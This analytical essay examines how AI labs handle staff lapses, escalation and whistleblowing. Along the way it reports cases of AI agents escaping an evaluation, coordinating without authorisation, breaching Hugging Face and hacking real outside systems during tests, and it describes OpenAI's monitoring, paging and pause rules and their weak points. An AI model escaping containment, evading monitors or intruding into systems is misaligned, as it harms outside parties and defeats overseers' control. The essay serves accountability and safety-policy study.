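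OpenAI has been far more open about the agents. Its shorter account quotes their reasoning at length, and it gave about 1,300 transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that investigated the incident at its request. METR praised this as an excellent precedent. But Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins ten days after the on-call staff gave their advice and two days after the leaders' response. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

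Government investigators may get further. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general, and separate state inquiries in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. It argues that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk making the company's defence for it. Sidney Dekker made a similar point about surgeons and hospitals. The focus of an investigation matters because whoever describes an accident largely chooses the remedy. A company can blame a "rogue agent" even more easily than a junior employee, who might have an email showing that they were told to hurry.

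OpenAI has not announced whether it disciplined, coached or thanked any of the people who noticed the warning signs. There are good reasons not to name them, but OpenAI could still publish how it classified the June decision and why. Its staff would then know what to expect after the next difficult decision.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

In August, OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It was still reviewing how its staff had handled the earlier signs.

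The biggest change is that responders to the most severe alerts now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas the on-call staff in June apparently needed a reason to stop it. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, only a false alarm excuses responders from pausing. The alarm of 27 June was not false, since responders had confirmed that agents were causing the activity, so the new rule would have required them to pause if the alert counted as severe enough.

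OpenAI was still working out the levels of severity when it published its technical report. The report's examples of behaviour that may require escalation include attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The June responders had seen at least the unauthorised coordination. The planned protocol also covers misbehaviour that employees notice themselves, which should help a team like the one that saw the message board in May.

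OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI is building tools that would end an evaluation if nobody answers, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

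Such rules make lapses easier to see, because a responder who ignores a mandatory pause leaves a record, while one who gives poor advice may not. However, a strict rule can wear out the people who apply it. Suppose responders receive 50 severe alerts a month and 49 are false. After a few months they may start calling alerts false within a minute or two and miss the real one because it looks like the rest. OpenAI could guard against this by having someone outside the on-call team recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts, including those whose dismissal caused no harm.

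The rules, as described in August, also don't clearly cover the warning that executives received by email. The two employees were complaining that a safeguard was inadequate, not reporting an agent that had misbehaved, and the reply they got was about a release date. A rule about who can stop a run won't help much if the people with that power have already decided that testing must not slow down.

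Meanwhile, in July, OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and divided the work by subject among senior staff elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and specialists may do the work well. But The Next Web objects that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. The leaders handling the July outage also lacked a complete view, so the new protocol will have to combine what the separate teams know.

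### Lapses disclosed by other labs

Labs sometimes act before any known harm. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, it described a separate incident in which a model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI paused the model. The people who decided to pause it may have had to defend a delay, and they deserve as much study as those who let the June evaluation run.

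The clearest example of a lab voluntarily disclosing a harmless lapse is from 2024, when Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. Outsiders would probably never have found out otherwise. The admission didn't make clear whether someone forgot the date, a manager allowed too little time, or the team knowingly let the deadline pass, and each of these calls for a different response.

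Lapses did lead to harm in the cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Its models broke into real outside systems during four security tests. They had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wrong setting is a typical human error. Many such errors must have no consequences because the model being tested does nothing with its access, but the same error becomes international news if the model is capable and persistent enough. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing.

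| Case | Did harm follow? | Who disclosed it? | What happened to the people involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late evaluations, disclosed 2024 | No known harm | Anthropic | Unknown |
| OpenAI's paused model, 2026 | None reported | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests, 2026 | Yes, intrusions into outside systems | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Meta's test, 2026 | Yes, an intrusion into outside systems | Meta | Unknown |

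These cases can't show how common lapses are. A lab that reports four incidents may have had more than a lab that reports none, or it may look harder and admit more. The last column would look the same whether the labs had coached or dismissed everyone involved, which is a greater problem for anyone trying to learn how labs treat their staff.

### Blaming an employee in public

Labs rarely blame an individual publicly for a lapse. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and accused them of mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. Two earlier cases at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are closer to an engineer bypassing a safeguard.

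In February 2025, users discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. He added that the person had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change.

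In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users again noticed first. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

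Neither change was entirely harmless, because both affected what the public read, but no physical injury is known to have followed. xAI named nobody in either case and did not say what happened to the employees. Colleagues could probably still have identified a recent arrival from OpenAI, and Babuschkin's description gave them a reason to worry about how the company would describe their own mistakes.

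By his account, the February change looks like at-risk behaviour. The employee meant to help and seems not to have seen the danger in acting alone. A manager following Marx would have coached the employee, then asked why one person could change a public chatbot's instructions without a second person's approval. The May statement leaves unclear whether the individual took a careless shortcut or committed deliberate sabotage, because "unauthorized" covers both. It is more useful about the system, since xAI admitted that its review could be bypassed and said what it would change. Some of those changes would have made just as much sense in February, when the company explained the incident by saying that a newcomer had not absorbed its culture.

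## What AI labs' rules protect and punish

An engineer deciding whether to admit skipping an evaluation needs to know how the lab will respond. Past cases give little guidance because labs seldom disclose what happened to the people involved. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on reporting, and some laws now protect AI workers who report. Nearly all of these rules are about retaliation. They forbid a lab to punish someone for raising a concern but leave it free to punish the same person for the lapse.

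That gap matters a great deal to people who report themselves, but rarely to those who report a colleague or an executive. If engineer B admits skipping an evaluation and loses a bonus, B's manager can truthfully say the penalty was for skipping the evaluation, not for reporting it.

### Anthropic's noncompliance reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining a process for reporting breaches of the policy. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names, and can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

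Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and, if it confirms one, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not confirm. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

Anthropic also has a separate, more detailed policy on these reports, first published in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an assessment by a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, this first version covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and other misconduct fell under unpublished policies. Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally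 about a possible breach.

An informal question could suit engineer B, who may not know whether the team's habit breaks the policy. However, Anthropic did not explain in its announcement of the change what happens to someone whose question reveals their own breach.

Parts of this system handle harmless lapses well. The duty to tell the board promptly depends on risk rather than damage, so engineer C's untested model could trigger it before anyone was hurt. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers don't assess substantive outcomes, which limits what they can conclude about safety, but they can find a skipped step even in a year without accidents. The company also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice a missing result.

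The commitments' only guide to how severe a response should be is the word "proportional", and Anthropic does not specify whether that means proportional to the damage, the risk or the engineer's state of mind. Parkland Hospital's old points scheme was proportional to damage. The commitments also don't include a lighter response for people who report their own lapses. An investigator might well be lenient with them, but B can't rely on that when deciding whether to report.

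The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to deploy models, interprets the policy and makes sure the work has enough resources. These duties could conflict with judging a lapse. If B skipped the evaluation because the lab had too few evaluators, the report could reach the person responsible for providing them, so B would have good reason to choose another recipient.

A lab can also respond to a lapse by changing the rule. After running evaluations behind schedule in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between them from three months to six. It argued that the delay had produced better tests and that the old interval made teams favour frequent testing over thoroughness. But a lab that relaxes every rule its staff break will soon have few lapses to report without being any safer. Anthropic at least published its reasons, so outsiders can judge whether the old rule was bad.

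### OpenAI's two kinds of report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. After a credible report of misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and discusses the findings with colleagues such as personnel staff. The investigator and "the appropriate manager" then settle the outcome and any discipline. A safety concern leads to a review that OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. The Compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and they can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee.

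The three engineers' lapses would probably not all follow the same route. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include breaches of the law on AI safety and "intentional violations" of its own safety policies. Engineer A forgot the evaluation, so A's lapse looks more like a safety concern. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework. B and C skipped the evaluation on purpose, which puts both under misconduct. Reason's tree also groups B and C together.

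A cannot be sure of the gentler route, though. OpenAI's general definition of misconduct includes breaking any company policy, and its security examples, such as bypassing access controls, do not mention intent. California also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so A's forgetfulness could put OpenAI in breach of the law. The policy treats breaches of the law as misconduct even if they are unintentional. A probably did not personally break the law, since the legal duty falls on the company, but the policy does not settle the point.

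The policy forbids retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. Some exclusion is necessary because a manager must be able to tell someone who has raised a concern that their work is poor. However, a vindictive manager could also pass off a retaliatory review as performance management. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, defines retaliation more broadly. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) lists negative performance reviews among the forms of retaliation that a company might prohibit.

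OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes misconduct may have occurred, and people describing their own lapses easily meet that test. The company therefore can't punish B for sending the report. But the policy's main text doesn't reduce the penalty for the lapse B reports. OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent and sound reasoning, but it doesn't promise to judge employees' lapses the same way.

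OpenAI bans retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct. This might prevent some lapses, because an engineer whose manager orders a release without the required evaluation has a written basis for refusing.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly followed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The remaining problems include the lack of an appeal and uncertainty about whether employees could go to court to enforce the promise not to retaliate. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so they can dismiss someone without giving a reason. AIWI warns that such contracts typically preserve management's discretion whatever a policy promises.

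AIWI also reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first reported internally, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as others:

(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3.

They describe different groups, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. An employer also can't easily retaliate against someone who went straight to a regulator without its knowledge. AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, which is sensible for the employee, but a lab with an untested model in use would lose time while its engineer looked for a lawyer.

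### Microsoft, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In January 2026, AIWI found that three other labs, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. xAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025) that it had a private policy covering only its employees.

Some companies include shorter promises in their safety frameworks, the public documents that explain how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of them. Microsoft's framework refers staff to existing channels that allow anonymity and protect them from retaliation. xAI's promises to protect people who report noncompliance, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. An engineer who forgot to test a model that proved to be weak would probably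 not have an imminent threat to report. The frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, contained little or nothing on speaking up.

Any of these companies could have an unpublished policy that is generous to people who report themselves. The Future of Life Institute's survey might not have revealed such a policy, because none of its 16 questions about whistleblowing concerns a person's own lapse.

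### How the frameworks scored on risk culture

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or lower on risk culture, meaning attention to risk in everyday work. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for interviewing engineers about early signs of risk and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for mandatory security training and xAI for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

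Scores for speaking up varied more. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Stelling and colleagues say eight developers scored 10% or lower on this measure too, but these five scored higher, so at most seven could have.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores describe documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. OpenAI lost marks because its framework lacked a promise of protection from retaliation, although its separate reporting policy contains one. xAI scored well in the same year that employees twice changed Grok's public behaviour without the required review. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an engineer would dare to admit a lapse.

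The scores for auditing may be more useful, because an auditor can find harmless lapses that nobody reports. Seven developers, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. Outside review was more common. G42 scored 90% for promising annual audits of whether it follows its framework, and Anthropic scored 75% for its procedural reviews.

### What the law adds

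California, New York and the European Union require large AI developers to manage severe risks, but differ in how they protect people who report breaches. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Who can rely on it | What they can report |
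|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No whistleblower section of its own; workers rely on the state's general labour law | Under the labour law, suspected breaches of law or substantial and specific dangers to the public |
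| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Actual or potential breaches of the AI Act |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Few harmless lapses will look that dangerous. But the act also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework required the evaluation that A forgot, A's report may be protected even though nobody was hurt. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

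The act covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, so A doesn't have to go outside the company to be protected. That is an advantage over the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law that, AIWI explains, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only internally.

SB 53 still protects the report but not the lapse, and the two can be hard to separate. Suppose the lab learns from A's confession that the evaluation never ran, and gives A a formal warning. A could argue that the report led to the warning. The lab could reply that it warns everyone whose missed evaluations it discovers, however it discovers them. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the act requires the employer to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate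 reasons. A lab that responds the same way to lapses it finds in audits would have a good defence, and a stronger one than a lab that improvises its response each time.

The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and inform directors and officers every quarter. AIWI could not find explicit commitments to monthly or quarterly updates in OpenAI's January policy, though the company may provide them in practice. Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates, similar to those the act requires.

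New York's act will require large developers to follow their published frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Once the act takes effect, skipping an evaluation that the framework requires could break the law, in which case the state's labour law would cover reports of it. The labour law forbids retaliation for a report but does not excuse the reported conduct.

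The EU directive defines retaliation more broadly than OpenAI does, since its examples include negative performance assessments and disciplinary measures. It also shields people from liability for making a report, but they remain liable under ordinary law for acts that were not necessary to reveal the breach. B did not need to skip an evaluation to report that someone had skipped it, so the directive gives B no immunity for skipping it.

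None of the three laws gives a lab's engineers anything like the immunity that Danish air traffic controllers have.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined it. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

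The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October and each gave an account online. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak wrote that the company had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI said it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.

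Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also denied leaking to the press concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

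OpenAI disputes this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It has not published the specific reasons, perhaps to protect confidential information or the privacy of those involved.

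Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job legitimately includes talking to an auditor can still send it something the company had forbidden. When OpenAI (2026) published its reporting policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements prohibit except in legally protected disclosures. The policy protects reports to government bodies, but METR is a private non-profit, so Korbak's messages to it might not have counted as protected reports, even if he wrote them to improve safety.

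Wang's case is closer to an ordinary lapse. If her account is right, a manager using a just-culture guide would ask why the IT department left the access open and whether colleagues often kept access they no longer needed. The manager would also need to know what she opened, when and why. If she read the executive's messages for reasons unrelated to her work, the unfinished IT request would excuse very little. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a harmless mistake or a deliberate breach.

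Nobody has accused the three of skipping an evaluation or disabling a safeguard, and OpenAI has not suggested that any of them reported themselves. The case therefore can't show how OpenAI would treat B for admitting a missed test. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI's staff have become less willing to report lapses. The letter describes current employees as afraid to speak, but its writers had just lost their jobs and were defending their reputations. Counts of internal reports before and after October would be better evidence, though not conclusive.

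The dismissals could still discourage reporting if staff believe the researchers' version, whether or not it is accurate. In the earlier arithmetic, an engineer who kept quiet about a skipped evaluation faced an average loss of 2 units, and dismissal cost 200. Even if the lab promised full immunity, an engineer who thought that there was more than a 1% chance of dismissal after reporting would do better to stay silent, because

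1% × 200 = 2 units.

Few employees could read the published policies, follow the news from October and put the chance confidently below 1%.

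## A disciplinary scheme for AI labs, step by step

A lab has to announce the consequences of each kind of lapse in advance and keep to them often enough for staff to believe it, because a general promise of fairness will not reassure an engineer who fears dismissal. A scheme that does this needs nine steps. No lab is known to have tried them all together, and the support for individual steps ranges from decades of use in aviation to little more than common sense.

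| Step | Main support | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions that engineers request in advance | Marx's point that rules do not fit every situation | Untested at labs |
| Logs and random audits | The arithmetic of deterrence | Sound in theory, but nobody knows how many lapses labs would catch |
| Reports to a team outside the chain of command | NASA's and Naviair's systems | Long use in aviation |
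| A panel that does not know the outcome | Experiments on outcome bias | Tested on individuals, not on disciplinary panels |
| Graded responses | Marx's categories, and Wachter and Pronovost's fixed penalties | Common in hospitals, with little evidence of safer care |
| Smaller penalties for prompt self-reports | Kaplow and Shavell's model | Aviation has tested immunity, mostly for honest mistakes |
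| Review of the manager who set the deadline | Dekker's criticism of blaming subordinates | Hardly tested |
| Appeal | AIWI's criticism of OpenAI's policy for lacking one | Effect on reporting unknown |
| Anonymised results for all staff | Junior doctors' fear of inquiries they had never seen | Untested |

### Asking before skipping

An engineer who has two days until release and an evaluation that takes four needs a legitimate way to postpone the evaluation. They could send a short request that gives the reason, sets a date for the missing test and proposes temporary safeguards, such as limiting the model to ten named users and giving it no internet access. Someone who is not responsible for the release date would answer within half a day. A slower answer would not help engineers in a hurry, who are the most likely to skip an evaluation.

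An exception should postpone the evaluation, never cancel it. In the earlier arithmetic, skipping an evaluation saved 1 unit of effort. Suppose a request takes 0.1 units to write and approvers grant half of them. If approval cancelled the evaluation, asking would cost an average of

0.1 + 50% × 1 = 0.6 units.

Engineers lose 1 unit if they run the evaluation without asking, so even those with plenty of time would ask. If approval only postpones the work, they lose 1.1 units by asking, and will ask only when the delay is worth the extra 0.1 to them.

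If someone refuses to approve a release, the lab has to postpone it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use industrial disasters to argue to AI developers that letting people raise concerns is not enough to prevent accidents. The organisation must also have agreed beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive, so that nobody has to argue the point each time. At a lab, this would mean that no model goes into use without a test result or an approved exception, no matter who is waiting for it.

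Exceptions could themselves become a bad habit. If approvers grant the same exception three times in a quarter, the lab should allow more time for that evaluation or openly change the rule. Approvers should also refuse an exception when there is a specific warning sign, such as the hacking results that engineer C knew about.

The procedure also makes later cases easier to judge. An engineer who skipped a test without taking ten minutes to file a request has a weaker claim that the risk seemed justified.

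### Finding out about lapses

Where software can match every required evaluation to a completed run, the lab should check them all and block any model that is missing one. It should use random audits for lapses that software judges badly, such as a careless test or an alert that someone closed without reading. Auditors should sample cases regardless of outcome. Plaum and colleagues warn that hospitals that investigate only the cases that end badly miss poor care that has excellent results.

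Logs should cover decisions as well as test runs. Kroll and colleagues note that programming tools automatically keep exact histories of code, while people record changes in goals and requirements haphazardly, if at all. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on legal responsibility for severe AI harms, proposes that developers document their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them. Without such records, a panel could judge engineer B for skipping the test but not the manager who left no time for it.

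Self-reports raise a different problem. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer information. They suggest that the two aims may require separate systems.

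An AI lab can't completely separate safety reporting from discipline, because a report about an untested model often identifies the engineer, but it can give the two jobs to different people. A safety team with no say in pay or promotion would receive the reports and get the model tested. It would close cases of honest error itself and send a disciplinary panel only the cases where the engineer knowingly broke a rule, with the promised reduction in penalty already granted.

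Engineers should be able to report in whatever way is easiest. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but some came through at least ten others.

### A panel that does not know the outcome

The panel could have three members: an engineer from another team who knows the work, a safety specialist and someone from outside the lab. They would read a file that covers events only up to the engineer's action, apply the classification tests, and choose a response from a published scale. A separate team would deal with any harm by making repairs, apologizing and reporting to regulators.

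Telling the panel to ignore the outcome would not be enough, since Aiyer and colleagues found outcome bias even in people who said outcomes should not count. They also asked participants whether most people would have made the same decision, which is close to the substitution test. The average answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, was about 4.0 when the operation succeeded and 3.8 when it failed. The gap is small, but it suggests colleagues who answer the substitution question should not know the outcome either.

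Hiding the outcome will not always help the engineer. In Plaum and colleagues' study, some doctors seemed to judge poor care more leniently when the outcome was good. A panel that doesn't know the outcome will therefore probably be kinder to A after an accident, and harder on C after a lucky escape, than a panel that does.

Medical researchers have long kept facts from committees to reduce bias. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* warns that a committee can still be biased if the person who summarises a case knows the hidden fact and exaggerates or downplays details. The lab should therefore have someone who does not know the outcome write the summary, or give the panel the original records.

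Small details can also reveal what reviewers aren't supposed to know. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death* describes reviewers who read case summaries to judge how men in a prostate cancer screening trial had died. The order and timing of a man's tests gave them clues about which trial group he had been in. After stricter rules for writing the summaries took effect, the share of cases in which reviewers could not tell the man's group rose from 33% to 45% for one group and from 30% to 48% for the other.

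A lab could run the same check by asking panel members to guess whether harm followed. Most lapses are harmless, and members who always guessed "harmless" would usually be right, so the lab would have to mix in disguised old cases, some of which ended badly. Those cases would also show whether different panels classify the same conduct the same way. If an accident makes the news, none of this will work unless the panel has already decided.

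### What happens to engineers A, B and C

Suppose that software does not yet check every evaluation and that auditors catch one skipped evaluation in five. The lab would respond to the three engineers as follows.

| Engineer | Reports within two working days | Caught by an audit | Does it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forgot | Thanks and no penalty | No penalty, if A had not noticed | Better reminders, less work or a different task |
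| B took the team's usual shortcut | Runs the evaluation, has a coaching session and waits for any release bonus | Also receives a formal warning, loses the bonus and cannot approve releases for four weeks | Cannot approve releases for three months, then loses the role |
| C ignored a warning and falsified the record | Receives a final warning and cannot certify tests for at least a year | Dismissal in most cases | Dismissal |

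The safety team closes A's case without a panel and asks for software that blocks untested models. If A remembers the evaluation on Wednesday and says nothing, A is from then on knowingly letting colleagues use an untested model, and a panel would treat the silence as a deliberate lapse. The two days therefore run from when a person notices the lapse.

The panel classifies B's lapse as at-risk behaviour, and the whole team gets coaching. B loses perhaps 1.5 units by running the evaluation and attending the session, less than the average loss of 2 from staying silent when an audit would lead to a penalty of 10.

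Marx would coach B even if an auditor found the lapse. The extra penalty here is for not reporting it. The lab would make prompt reporting a required safety practice, as Danish law does for air traffic controllers, and B would have broken that rule too. The 10-unit total for a warning, a lost bonus and four weeks without release authority is a guess, and the lab would have to adjust these penalties after seeing whether people report.

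B's whole team has the same habit, so the lab should first coach everyone, fix the deadline and announce a date. After that date, it should penalise only those who don't report skips.

A heavier penalty for repetition can discourage the first report. Suppose a lapse on record raises the penalty for the next one from 10 units to 20, and B sees a 40% chance of skipping again and keeping quiet. Reporting now adds

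40% × 20% × 10 = 0.8 units

to B's expected loss, for a total of 2.3. Silence costs 2 units plus a one-in-five chance of the same 0.8, or 2.16 in all, so B stays silent. If a self-reported lapse counted half as much towards repetition, reporting would cost 1.9 units and B would report.

If dismissal would be a loss of 200 units to C and auditors catch one false record in five, C's expected loss from staying silent is 40 units. C would therefore report even if the final warning and the loss of authority felt like a loss of 30. This result depends on auditors comparing records with logs. If they read only the forms and caught one false entry in 50, the expected loss from silence would fall to 4 units and C would keep quiet. Whether or not C confesses, the lab should recheck every evaluation that C has certified.

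A false record would make B's case much worse too, because colleagues would have relied on it. The panel would judge the false entry separately from the skip, and B could lose the authority to certify tests even without C's warning sign. But if the lab's form accepts only "done" as an answer, the lab should fix the form before accusing anyone of lying.

### Managers, appeals and published results

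When a deadline contributed to a lapse, the panel should open a case on whoever set it. If a manager allowed two days for a four-day evaluation without knowing how long it took, that would be human error. If the manager knew but assumed the team would cope, the choice looks like at-risk behaviour. A manager who ordered the release after an approver had refused an exception may have been reckless. The same scale of responses would apply to the manager as to the engineer, and the manager could not sit on either panel.

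The US Air Force offers a precedent. In 2014 investigators found that officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to monthly tests. According to a Defense Department (2014) briefing, the Air Force removed nine leaders for poor oversight, although none of them had taken part, and the commander of the missile wing resigned. A general said the cheating had never endangered the weapons. But the scandal was already public, so the case does not show that an employer would act as firmly over a lapse that was not public.

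An engineer or manager should be able to appeal to a board committee or an outside arbitrator. Grounds could include new evidence, a panel member who knew the outcome, or a lighter response to someone else who did the same thing. An appeal should never increase the penalty, or people with good cases will be afraid to appeal. If the lab settles an appeal, the settlement should not require the employee to stay silent. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

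Every quarter, the lab would tell all staff about recent cases, without names. An entry might read: "An engineer skipped an evaluation to meet a deadline and reported it the next day. The engineer and the manager who set the deadline both received coaching. The team now has two more days." If there were fewer than five cases, the lab could hold them until the next quarter. Colleagues would still recognise some cases, so the person concerned should see the wording first.

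### Strict penalties for catastrophic risks

Someone might accept all of this for a hospital but reject it for a lab whose model could help kill thousands of people. If forgetting a test could contribute to that many deaths, perhaps the lab should dismiss A so that everyone else checks twice. Fear of dismissal might make engineers more careful in ways that no log can measure, and it might drive forgetful people out of safety work.

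The missile officers worked under a standard much like this. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they had to get 100%. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, said they had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass (Garamone, *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force*). She had often heard that the system could be "very punitive" over minor issues.

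Investigators confirmed involvement in the cheating in 79 of the 88 cases they reviewed, counting officers who knew about it and said nothing. They concluded that fear of failure had kept crews from finding and correcting their own weaknesses. The Air Force discovered the cheating only because agents on a drug investigation had searched some officers' phones. It then made the tests pass-fail and stopped recording individual scores, according to Michigan Public (2014).

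Punishment may also have contributed to a Japanese rail disaster. In April 2005 a commuter train entered a curve at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70, and 107 people died. Adachi (2025) reports in *Legislation Governing Railway Safety in Japan* that the transport ministry believes the driver braked late because he was listening closely to his conductor and the dispatcher while thinking of excuses for an earlier delay. He feared the company would send him for retraining, which drivers regarded as a punishment. The schedule was also tight.

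The ministry (MLIT) responded by requiring equipment that automatically slows or stops trains approaching such curves too fast. A presentation hosted by the ministry shows that the railway company has since exempted human error from discipline and negative appraisals. The company wanted staff to report what only they could know about how an error happened.

Both employers punished small faults harshly, so neither case proves that harsh penalties for grave errors would fail. Nor can anybody be certain what the driver was thinking. But the cases do show the harm that strict penalties can do, which can be weighed against their benefit. Suppose engineers forget 5 evaluations in every 1,000 and, under a lenient policy, notice and report 4 of them. One untested model stays in use without anybody knowing. If strict penalties cut the share they report from 80% to 20%, fewer untested models would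 go unnoticed only if engineers forgot fewer than 1.25 evaluations in every 1,000. These numbers are invented, but supporters of strict penalties have to believe either that fear greatly reduces forgetting or that it hardly affects reporting.

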